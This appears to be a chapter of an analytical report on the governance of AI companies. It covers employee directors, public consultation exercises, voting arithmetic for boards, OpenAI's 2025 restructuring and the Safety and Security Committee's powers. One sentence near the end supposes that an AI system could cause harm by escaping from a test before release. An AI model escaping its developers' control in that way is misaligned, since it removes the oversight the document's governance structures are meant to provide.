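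Employee directors may have more effect with more seats. In German companies with over 2,000 employees, they hold half the seats, though shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018) found in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* that skilled workers at such companies were better protected against layoffs when their industry declined, and earned about 3.3 percent less in return. Employees at an AI company might likewise use their votes to protect their jobs, including when the board wants to halt a project.

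These studies measured wages, investment, productivity, survival and job security, none of which shows whether a board handles rare, severe risks well. A company could recklessly risk other people's lives, avoid disaster by luck, and still look successful on every measure.

Counting disasters would not show whether employee directors reduce the risk of one. Suppose researchers followed 500 companies with employee directors and 500 without for ten years. If each company without them had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster every year, the researchers should expect five disasters in that group. If employee directors halved the risk, they should expect two or three in the other group. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

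Better information is the benefit most likely to carry over to an AI company. If employees had elected two of OpenAI's six directors in 2023, those two might have warned the others how the staff would react to Altman's dismissal. They might also have voted against it, in which case the dismissal would have needed the votes of all four other directors.

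## Public consultation and broader boards since 2023

An AI company could also give more say to people who neither work for it nor invest in it. Their influence would depend on their role. People the company consults can only advise it. A director can read the board's papers and vote, but the other directors can outvote them. Someone with a veto can block a decision alone but cannot choose what happens instead.

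One body can have different rights over different matters. Anthropic's trustees elect most of its directors and advise on its Responsible Scaling Policy, but they cannot veto a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, can veto releases. The companies have consulted the public several times since 2023 but have not offered it a seat or a veto.

### What the companies asked the public

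In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being, according to its announcement of the grants, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten winners, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

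Some of the teams found more agreement than the public debate about AI suggests. One, Collective Dialogues, asked Americans to help write guidelines for AI assistants on divisive subjects such as vaccines. More than 72 percent of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike supported each guideline. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and majority voting overrode them.

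Other findings from the grants are a reason for caution about acting on a single consultation. Many teams saw opinions change, sometimes from one day to the next. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, which made them more favourable to how the models behaved.

OpenAI then formed a team to build public input into its models. In 2025 the team asked roughly 1,000 English readers in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of several prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the two rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political, sexual and graphic content, and around criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

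The participants never read the Model Spec, and OpenAI's researchers had picked the prompts, so the 80 percent figure does not mean that people endorsed the document. OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the company's rules, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers also weighed dangers that participants had no reason to consider when judging one answer at a time, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not checked the final proposals with the participants.

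Anthropic trained a model on rules that members of the public helped write. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it sought about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that participants could vote on proposed rules for a chatbot or add their own. The researchers turned the rules with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles used to grade the model's answers during training.

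*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on principles drawn from the public with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories, including age and disability. That is encouraging, but the experiment compared only one public document with one internal document, so the difference could come from particular principles that Anthropic's staff might also have written.

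Anthropic decided which principles from the experiment to keep, and in 2024 it added one, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution. "Many people at Anthropic and beyond" contributed to it, as did several Claude models, according to *Claude's Constitution*. The political theorist Hélène Landemore objects that a small internal team wrote it with a handful of outside experts, and without the millions of people who use Claude. She is equally critical of OpenAI's grants, on which she was an adviser, writing in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that they "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

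Later exercises reached many more people but gave them no more power. In December 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question Claude users in 159 countries for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. At about the same time it paid for a survey of 51,993 Americans. Only 15 percent of them trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey (Anthropic, 2026). Only 20 percent trusted the federal government, while 43 percent trusted independent experts. Respondents who distrust the companies therefore do not necessarily want elected politicians to make these decisions instead.

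*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google and Meta had also commissioned public deliberation by 2024. Participants in Meta's forums answer questions before and after discussing the issues, so that researchers can see whether discussion changes their views. Sulots, writing for Stanford University, reported that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a forum on AI chatbots. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* brought in Microsoft and four other companies but had only 503 participants, from the United States and India. The companies could decline the advice from any of these projects.

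The Collective Intelligence Project says in *Democracy and AI* that its tests of AI models for cultural competence and moral reasoning influenced safety decisions and release planning during 2025. If so, outside views have come close to one of the most important decisions developers make. However, this is the organisation's own account of its success, and the developers were free to ignore the results.

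### The OpenAI nonprofit commission

In April 2025, while civic groups were campaigning over its plans to restructure, OpenAI chose the members of a commission to advise on its nonprofit's charitable work. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* lists them as the labour and civil rights activist Dolores Huerta, the former media executive Monica Lozano, Robert Ross of the California Endowment and the political adviser Jack Oliver. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, coordinated the group.

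The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months. It did not draw a random sample, and several of the listening sessions it quotes covered parts of California. It wrote that the organisations represented over 7 million Americans, but most of those people never spoke to the commission. The commissioners also acknowledged that some communities were sceptical of the process.

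The commissioners' ten recommendations covered governance as well as charity. They asked for a binding charter of mission and values, directors whose highest loyalty was to the public mission, guaranteed funding from the for-profit company, and a fair valuation of any assets transferred to the nonprofit. They wanted continuing oversight by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They also proposed an emergency fund for community groups, term limits for staff who award grants, and a promise that the nonprofit's executives would always be human.

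The commission wanted the public to have ways to register dissent and a published record of how outside input had changed the nonprofit's behaviour. It did not ask for a set number of board seats for the public or a public vote on model releases. Even if OpenAI had accepted every recommendation, most people would still have had only a consultative role.

The recommendations were not binding, as Newsday reported. In a short statement that OpenAI published, the directors thanked the commission and described what it had heard from community leaders and frontline practitioners as "valuable input", but they did not commit to any particular proposal. In the same month OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups, which resembled the emergency fund that the commission wanted. A grant programme was the easiest item to accept because it left the board's powers unchanged.

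The commissioners also called for an independent public report card after a year, covering OpenAI and its competitors. This could give advice some force after it is delivered, because a board that ignores a published recommendation may have to explain itself. But a board willing to accept the embarrassment can still ignore it.

### Binding power over a single post

Meta's Oversight Board has more power than any of these groups, but over a much narrower range of decisions. Meta, then called Facebook, set it up in 2020 to hear appeals over what people may post on its platforms. The company initially put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board, so that managers could not cut its budget after an unwelcome ruling. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. The board's advice on general policy is not binding, but Meta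 must respond to it publicly.

The board used both kinds of power in the case of Donald Trump's accounts. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's decision to suspend him but objected to the suspension being indefinite, and gave the company six months to decide on a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. These changes affected far more posts than the Oversight Board could review. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing them hastily, but it could not reverse them. It also had no say over Meta's AI models, budget or chief executive.

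An AI company could copy this design by letting an outside panel rule on questions such as whether a model had passed a promised safety test. The panel would need access to the evidence and a quick procedure, because releasing a model is harder to undo than removing a post.

Several vetoes would block more dangerous releases than one would, but also more safe ones. Suppose three bodies can each block a release, and each independently judges correctly 70 percent of the time. A dangerous model gets through only if all three are wrong, which happens in 0.3³ = 2.7 percent of cases, while a safe model gets through in 0.7³ = 34 percent of cases because all three must be right. Whether the extra vetoes are worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one.

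### When more judges help

A board can also include more people by adding seats and deciding by majority. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in 1785. His jury theorem applies when a question has one right answer, each voter is more likely than not to find it, and voters' errors are independent. Under those conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

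If each of five directors is right 70 percent of the time, at least three are right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With eleven directors, the figure is about 92 percent. The theorem also implies that if people are usually wrong, a larger group of them is more likely to reach the wrong answer.

| Chance that each director is right | Majority of five is right | Majority of eleven is right |
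|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 55% | 59% | 63% |
| 70% | 84% | 92% |

Boards with an even number of members can also tie. OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. If each director on a board that size is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right in 74 percent of votes and wrong in 7 percent. The other 19 percent are ties, and the motion fails.

Directors' errors are rarely independent, because they read the same papers and hear the same managers. Suppose management's report is right 70 percent of the time, and every director relies on it for half of all questions. On the other half, they judge independently with the same accuracy. A majority of five directors is then right about 77 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven about 81 percent. The six extra directors add only 4 percentage points, compared with 8 if all judgments were independent. If the directors always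 rely on the report, the eleventh director adds nothing. OpenAI's old board would have had this problem at any size, as long as its members learned about products mainly from Altman.

Common interests can do more damage. Suppose four of eleven directors always vote to release a model, perhaps because they own shares or owe their seats to the chief executive, and the other seven are each right 70 percent of the time. When the right decision is to withhold the model, at least six of those seven must vote to withhold it, which happens in only 33 percent of cases. The board would make the right decision in 73 percent of these cases if only two directors always voted for release, and in 92 percent if all eleven judged independently. A minority too small to control the board can therefore decide the cases in which a mission guardian matters most.

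Adding members with less expertise can also make a board worse. If a board has five members who are each right 70 percent of the time and adds six who are each right 55 percent of the time, the accuracy of its majority vote falls from 84 percent to 79 percent. This is a serious objection to adding a few laypeople to a board that decides technical questions by simple majority.

The objection is weaker for a large panel. If 501 people are each right 55 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right in almost 99 percent of cases. This is the best mathematical argument for a citizens' assembly. But OpenAI's grant teams found that online recruits tended to share an optimism about AI. If a shared bias lowers each person's accuracy to 45 percent, the majority will be wrong in almost 99 percent of cases.

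The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a model will help an amateur make a weapon. How far a chatbot should go in discussing sex or politics is largely a matter of values. A broad group is useful for such questions because it shows what different people want and what they could accept.

### What research on boards has found

Most research on board size is about whether it affects a company's value. David Yermack's *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (1996) examined 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Companies with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. They were also more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor performance. Most of the loss in value appeared as boards grew from about four members to ten.

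Twelve years later, Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen argued in *Boards: Does one size fit all?* that the answer depends on the company. Value fell with board size among simpler companies but rose among complex ones (those that were large, diversified or heavily indebted), apparently because the extra outside directors gave useful advice. In companies that spent heavily on research, value was higher when insiders made up a larger share of the board, presumably because they understood the work.

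Leading AI companies are large and complex, which favours more outside directors, but they also depend on specialised research, which favours insiders. The study therefore gives no clear recommendation for OpenAI or Anthropic. It also defines success as value to investors, while a mission guardian exists partly to give up some of that value.

Cause and effect are hard to separate because companies choose their boards. A struggling company may add directors for help, which would make large boards look harmful even if they were not. When M. Babajide Wintoki, James Linck and Jeffry Netter accounted for past performance in a 2012 study of about 6,000 companies, they found no causal link between performance and either board size or independence.

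German law requires companies with more than 2,000 employees to have at least 12 supervisory board members, rising to 16 above 10,000 employees and 20 above 20,000. *Does Board Size Matter?*, by Dirk Jenter, Thomas Schmid and Daniel Urban, used these thresholds and found that larger boards reduced performance and value. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it concerns boards about twice the size of those at AI companies.

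Research on risk is more relevant to a company that might cause a disaster. Shijun Cheng found in 2008 that American companies with larger boards had steadier profits and share prices, probably because larger groups have to compromise and so avoid extreme choices. Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Scott Yonker reported in 2018 that companies with more diverse boards also had less volatile share prices and invested more in research. They measured diversity by directors' age, gender, ethnicity, education, financial expertise and experience on other boards.

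These results give some support to broader boards at AI companies, but a steady share price is a poor measure of public safety. A board that avoids extreme choices may be less likely to approve a reckless release, but also less likely to take a step as extreme as halting a very profitable model.

Studies of gender, the most heavily researched part of board composition, have mostly found small effects. Corinne Post and Kris Byron combined 140 studies in 2015 and found that companies with more women on the board had slightly higher accounting profits, but that women's share of seats had almost no relationship with market performance. Norway required public companies to fill at least 40 percent of board seats with women by 2008. An influential 2012 study by Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar found that the law had sharply reduced company values, but B. Espen Eckbo, Knut Nygaard and Karin Thorburn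 re-examined it a decade later and found no significant effect. The evidence gives little reason to expect that a more varied board would damage an AI company, or that changing the board's demographic mix alone would much improve the company's decisions.

### Speed, secrecy and expertise

Broad consultation takes time. The crisis over Altman's dismissal lasted five days, whereas the nonprofit commission worked for three months and Anthropic published its survey six months after the last responses came in. A company can use a consultation on that timetable to shape a standing rule, such as when to withhold a model, but not to decide whether to stop a training run that looks dangerous today.

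Secrecy is another obstacle. People judging an unreleased model may need to see its security weaknesses or the details of a dangerous capability, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Directors can see this material because they owe the company a duty of loyalty. A company could require a small citizens' panel to keep the material secret, but the rest of the public would then have to trust the panel much as it now has to trust the board.

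For these reasons the public's judgement is most useful on questions that change slowly, can be discussed openly, and depend on values. One such question is how much risk a company may impose on outsiders in return for faster medical progress. Estimating that risk for a particular model is work for experts. A board can let a broad group set the acceptable level of risk and a small, informed group apply it, though whoever estimates the risk will still have much of the real authority.

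Because time is short, Landemore proposes working in stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months. Live online discussions and then citizens' assemblies would correct the result. She accepts that AI models may distort the opinions they summarise, and that the companies would control the models. Companies that ignored the finished document would face only damage to their reputation, as governments do when they ignore the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

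In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) that companies and countries might prefer a shared slowdown in AI development to a race, but will not risk slowing down unless they can trust the others to do the same. Outside evaluators can help, but a company's rivals have little reason to trust evaluators that it engages and that apply its own definition of acceptable risk. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. Independence would make the assembly's findings easier to believe, but a company would have to obey them only if a law or contract required it.

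Nobody has published figures on how often directors of an AI company judge a release correctly, how far their errors overlap, or whether adding directors changes either, so the 70 percent in the examples above is an assumption. A board could begin to find out with little effort. Before discussing a release, each director would privately write down the probability that the model will cause a specified kind of incident within six months, and the company would later compare the answers with what happened. Companies release models often enough that this record could show within a few years how well directors foresee common failures, though catastrophes are too rare for it to show how well they foresee those.

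## OpenAI's restructuring and the attorneys general's terms, 2024 to 2025

After Altman's return, OpenAI's nonprofit board could still legally dismiss him, and investors still had no vote on its members. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give investors ordinary shares and end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could try to block the plan. In October 2025 they accepted a different plan, on terms that now define most of the nonprofit's powers.

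### Why investors wanted a new structure

OpenAI's investors held capped claims on its profits instead of ordinary stock, and had agreed that the mission came first. Fortune (2024) pointed out that they also stood to gain nothing from AGI itself, because OpenAI's licences did not cover it.

In 2019 OpenAI estimated it would need about $10 billion to build AGI. By the end of 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI (2024) wrote that at this scale investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

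In May 2025 OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's structure. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* noted that Bloomberg had reported the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, since investors can offer more money than a company seeks even if others stay away.

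The conditions that investors attached to their money are stronger evidence of their influence over the restructuring. Investors could not vote for a new structure, but these conditions could make keeping the old one very expensive. OpenAI acknowledged that recent investments depended on a prompt change of structure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had the right to take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed.

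### What the first plan would have taken away

Under the December 2024 plan, a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares in the new one and hire staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. It would lose its power over the chief executive, model releases and the company's mission, and keep only the votes of a minority stockholder.

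OpenAI argued that the shares would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history, and that the existing structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the company. But the nonprofit's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and controlling a leading AI developer was an unusually direct way to pursue that.

Former executives objected within a day. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags" and worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the business an excuse to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

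Legal experts, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees made the fullest case against the plan in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025). OpenAI's certificate of incorporation commits the nonprofit to ensuring that AGI benefits humanity but does not require OpenAI to build AGI. The signers argued that no amount of money could serve this purpose as well as control of OpenAI, so the nonprofit's directors would breach their duty by giving up that control.

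The signers also objected that the plan would leave nobody to enforce the mission on the public's behalf. An attorney general can act against a charity's directors, but only stockholders could sue the new company's directors for neglecting the mission, and most stockholders would want more profit. They also asked why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023, including nonprofit control and capped profits, had become obstacles a year later.

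OpenAI replied that it could not protect anyone from badly managed AGI if richer competitors built AGI first. It cited Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google's plan to spend $75 billion. This is a serious argument, because controlling a company that has fallen far behind achieves little. But it supports giving investors ordinary shares more than ending nonprofit control, unless investors would refuse to buy shares in a nonprofit-controlled company.

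A separate coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups petitioned the state's attorney general in April 2025. The coalition argued in the petition, which the San Francisco Foundation published, that he could act because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California. It asked him to have those assets valued and distributed to independent charities. OpenAI answered that the assets consisted mainly of the nonprofit's stake in the company, which had always served charitable purposes.

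The price was also in dispute. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion. In February Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, more than three times as much. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a sham by a competitor, and Musk did have reasons to disrupt its fundraising. Still, the offer drew attention to the value of the control that the nonprofit would have given up along with its claim on future profits.

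### Why the nonprofit kept control

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would continue to control the company. The business would still become a PBC with ordinary stock and no caps on returns. OpenAI (2025) said its board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the attorneys general a larger role. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024 and later hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. By her office's account, OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. A lawsuit from either of them could have delayed the restructuring past investors' deadlines, so they had considerable leverage even before filing one.

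OpenAI also had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in February the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Such rights protect a mission against investors, but they can equally protect the current directors and managers.

Investors seem to have minded the change very little. SoftBank's finance chief said that for his company "nothing has really changed". Investors would still get ordinary shares without a cap, and they may have doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers against them. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) says that a future board could in theory fire OpenAI's leaders again, but that this was extremely unlikely because Altman now had a much firmer hold on the board.

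The Not For Private Gain campaign was not satisfied either. In a second letter that month, it objected that the new company's directors would have no overriding duty to the mission unless the certificate of incorporation gave them one. The attorneys general then negotiated for five months and obtained such a duty for one category of decisions.

### Class N stock and the nonprofit's powers

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group. The day before, OpenAI had signed a memorandum of understanding with the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta (California Department of Justice, 2025). Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection with nearly the same terms. In exchange for OpenAI's commitments, both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal.

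The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N stock. Only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them at any time. These rights do not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns.

OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that when the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held 47 percent. The Foundation would still appoint every director if new share sales cut its stake to 10 percent. Microsoft could not appoint any, even though its stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's.

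OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation also allows stockholders to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Stockholders other than the Foundation, however, cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation, with its 26 percent stake, opposes a removal, the other stockholders need about 90 percent of their own votes to reach two-thirds. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10 percent, they would need only about 74 percent.

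Even if the stockholders succeeded in removing a director for holding back a profitable model, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so the stockholders could not install someone who would release it.

As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the statement of its mission;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
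- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other shares that vote on directors, with exceptions for Class B stock, including when the company issues it in acquisitions; or
- amend its founding documents in a way that harms the Class N holder more than others.

These rights make it hard for anyone to take the Foundation's powers without its consent. Anthropic's founding documents included an override for stockholders, whereas the California memorandum leaves the decision to give up the Class N stock to the Foundation's board. The main internal danger is therefore that the Foundation's directors will surrender its powers or never use them.

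### Dismissing the chief executive became harder

Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors. The article draws on an analysis by David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk.

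OpenAI Group then had seven voting directors, six of whom were not employees. Under the rule as Shopifreaks describes it, four of those six would have to vote for dismissal, so three could keep Altman in his job. Schizer reportedly said that Altman would need only two allies to stay. That would be correct if the rule counted all seven directors, because dismissal would then require five votes.

The Foundation's board can get around this rule by replacing directors on OpenAI Group's board who support the chief executive. At the time, the Foundation's board had eight members, the same seven people plus Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If four of the seven wanted to dismiss Altman and the rule required five votes, they would fail on OpenAI Group's board. But with Kolter's support they would have five of the eight votes on the Foundation's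 board, which is normally enough to replace the other two nonemployee directors of OpenAI Group. The Group's board could then vote again. This would take longer than the vote in November 2023 and give employees and investors more time to respond.

### Safety decisions and the mission

OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation makes an exception to a PBC's usual balancing duty. On "safety and security issues", directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

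If a delay for further tests would cost a company $2 billion in sales, the directors of a typical PBC could weigh that loss against the danger to the public. OpenAI Group's directors would have to ignore the loss, and this requirement would also give them a strong defence if an investor sued over the delay.

The duty limits the reasons directors may act on but does not determine what they should decide. They could conclude that a quick release serves the mission because the model will help doctors, or because OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful competitors. An outsider could find it very hard to tell whether they were sincere.

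The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. Under the memorandum, it is to have an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the two organisations. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. This discretion is valuable because thresholds may not cover dangers nobody thought to test for.

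The SSC's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all its board and committee meetings. He receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given on safety and security. This addresses part of the 2023 board's complaint about being poorly informed. But if managers keep a danger from the directors, the chair will not learn of it this way either.

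### Independence, reports and notice

Directors who sit on both boards owe their duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, but must balance the mission against other interests when they act for OpenAI Group. These duties conflict on matters such as executive pay, fundraising and lobbying. The conflict is smaller on safety and security, at least on paper, because both roles require directors to consider only the mission on those issues.

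OpenAI defends the overlap between the Foundation's and OpenAI Group's boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Two boards with different members might well issue conflicting instructions in an emergency. But the Foundation's right to remove OpenAI Group's directors is a weak check if nearly all of the Foundation's directors would have to remove themselves or their closest colleagues.

The attorneys general required only a small separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides the SSC's chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, filled that seat in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which put the Foundation's board at 11 members. Nine of them still served on both boards.

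Most of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship that could compromise their judgement, but OpenAI Group's board decides who qualifies. Only independent directors may sit on its committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. Directors who also sit on the nonprofit's board must take annual training on their separate duties. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer, who works for the company these directors are supposed to control, helps provide the training.

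The memorandum gives the Foundation the right to receive staff, technology and other help from OpenAI Group free of charge. If the two disagree over what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could use this right to obtain its own technical staff, which would make it less dependent on management's account of a model.

OpenAI Group must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is stricter than Delaware's rule for ordinary PBCs. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter.

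The Foundation must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a material reduction in the rights of Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not count as filed until it contains all the required information. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the notice.

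Advance notice gives the attorney general time to seek a court order before a deal closes, but no power to veto the deal. A deal is much easier to stop before closing than to undo afterward. The memorandum also requires advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but does not specify how many days.

### Who holds the six main decision rights

The table combines the October 2025 terms with Delaware's ordinary rules for corporations and the reported rule on dismissing the chief executive.

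| Decision | Who decides | Who else must approve | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | OpenAI Group's board, reportedly by two-thirds of its nonemployee directors | Nobody | A large enough minority of those directors, unless the Foundation replaces them |
| Release a model | OpenAI Group's managers and board | The SSC, on safety and security | The SSC or OpenAI Group's board |
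| Start or continue a training run | OpenAI Group's managers and board | Possibly the SSC, depending on its unpublished contract | OpenAI Group's board, and probably the SSC |
| Raise capital or sell the company | OpenAI Group's board | The Foundation, for a sale or for most new shares that vote on directors; stockholders, for a sale | The Foundation, where its approval is necessary |
| Change OpenAI Group's mission | OpenAI Group's board proposes the change | Stockholders and the Foundation | The Foundation; an attorney general could ask a court to intervene |
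| Take away the Foundation's powers | The Foundation's board, by giving up its Class N stock, or OpenAI Group's board and stockholders, by amending the certificate | The Foundation, for an amendment | The Foundation; an attorney general could ask a court to intervene |

The Foundation's rights are strongest over the mission and its own powers and weaker over money, because OpenAI Group can sell shares without the Foundation's approval if those shares carry no vote on directors. Each sale brings in investors who expect a return and whose support the company may need again.

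The SSC's authority over training is the least clear. The memorandum gives the SSC oversight of "model development and deployment", which would naturally include training, but the only drastic measure in it is halting a release. An AI system can cause harm before its release if employees use it inside the company or it escapes from a test, so whether the SSC can also halt training could be important.

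### The new agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. The two companies announced a new agreement on the day the restructuring closed. Microsoft (2025) supported the new structure and valued its stake at about $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with computing power.

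OpenAI had publicly said that its nonprofit board alone would determine whether the company had built AGI. The agreement ended that sole right by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's announcement did not explain who would choose the panel.

The panel protected Microsoft from an early declaration meant to cut off its rights. As Microsoft described the arrangement, the panel could only check a declaration OpenAI had made, so OpenAI could delay the decision by not making one.

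A verified declaration would also have smaller consequences than before. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless that access had already ended in 2030. But it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails".

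In 2023 Altman had told Congress that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", but the Foundation lost that right. The SSC could still hold back a dangerous system, but the Foundation could no longer withhold a safe one from Microsoft in order to share the benefits in some other way.

The companies changed their terms again six months later. Under the agreement announced in April (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. If he is right, the nonprofit's once very valuable power to declare AGI now has little or no commercial effect.

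### What the nonprofit gained and lost

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) argued that the new structure kept "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". The claim has some basis in the formal rules, because the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, while Anthropic's trust elects only a majority of Anthropic's. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, whereas Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they elect.

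The critics thought the outcome was much better than the December 2024 plan but worse than the capped-profit company. Not For Private Gain called it a "significant downgrade" from the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the business and the mission came first in every decision. Now the mission has clear priority only on safety and security. When OpenAI Group's directors decide whether to lobby against a law that would protect the public but cut profits, they may weigh the mission against those profits, unless the law counts as a safety issue.

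The critics also saw improvements. Both attorneys general could already oversee the old nonprofit, but the new terms set out specific duties, reports and meetings. OpenAI must also continue to publish its 2018 Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But OpenAI did not make the promise binding by putting it in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation.

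Whether the nonprofit receives more money under the new structure than the old one depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. The nonprofit reportedly held only about 2 percent of the old company but had the right to all profits above the caps. Suppose the caps would have limited everyone's returns to $1 trillion in total. If the company paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $10 billion under the old structure, but would receive $130 billion with its new 26 percent stake. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion under the old structure, but would receive $2.6 trillion under the new one. In this example, the old structure is better for the nonprofit once payouts exceed about $1.3 trillion.

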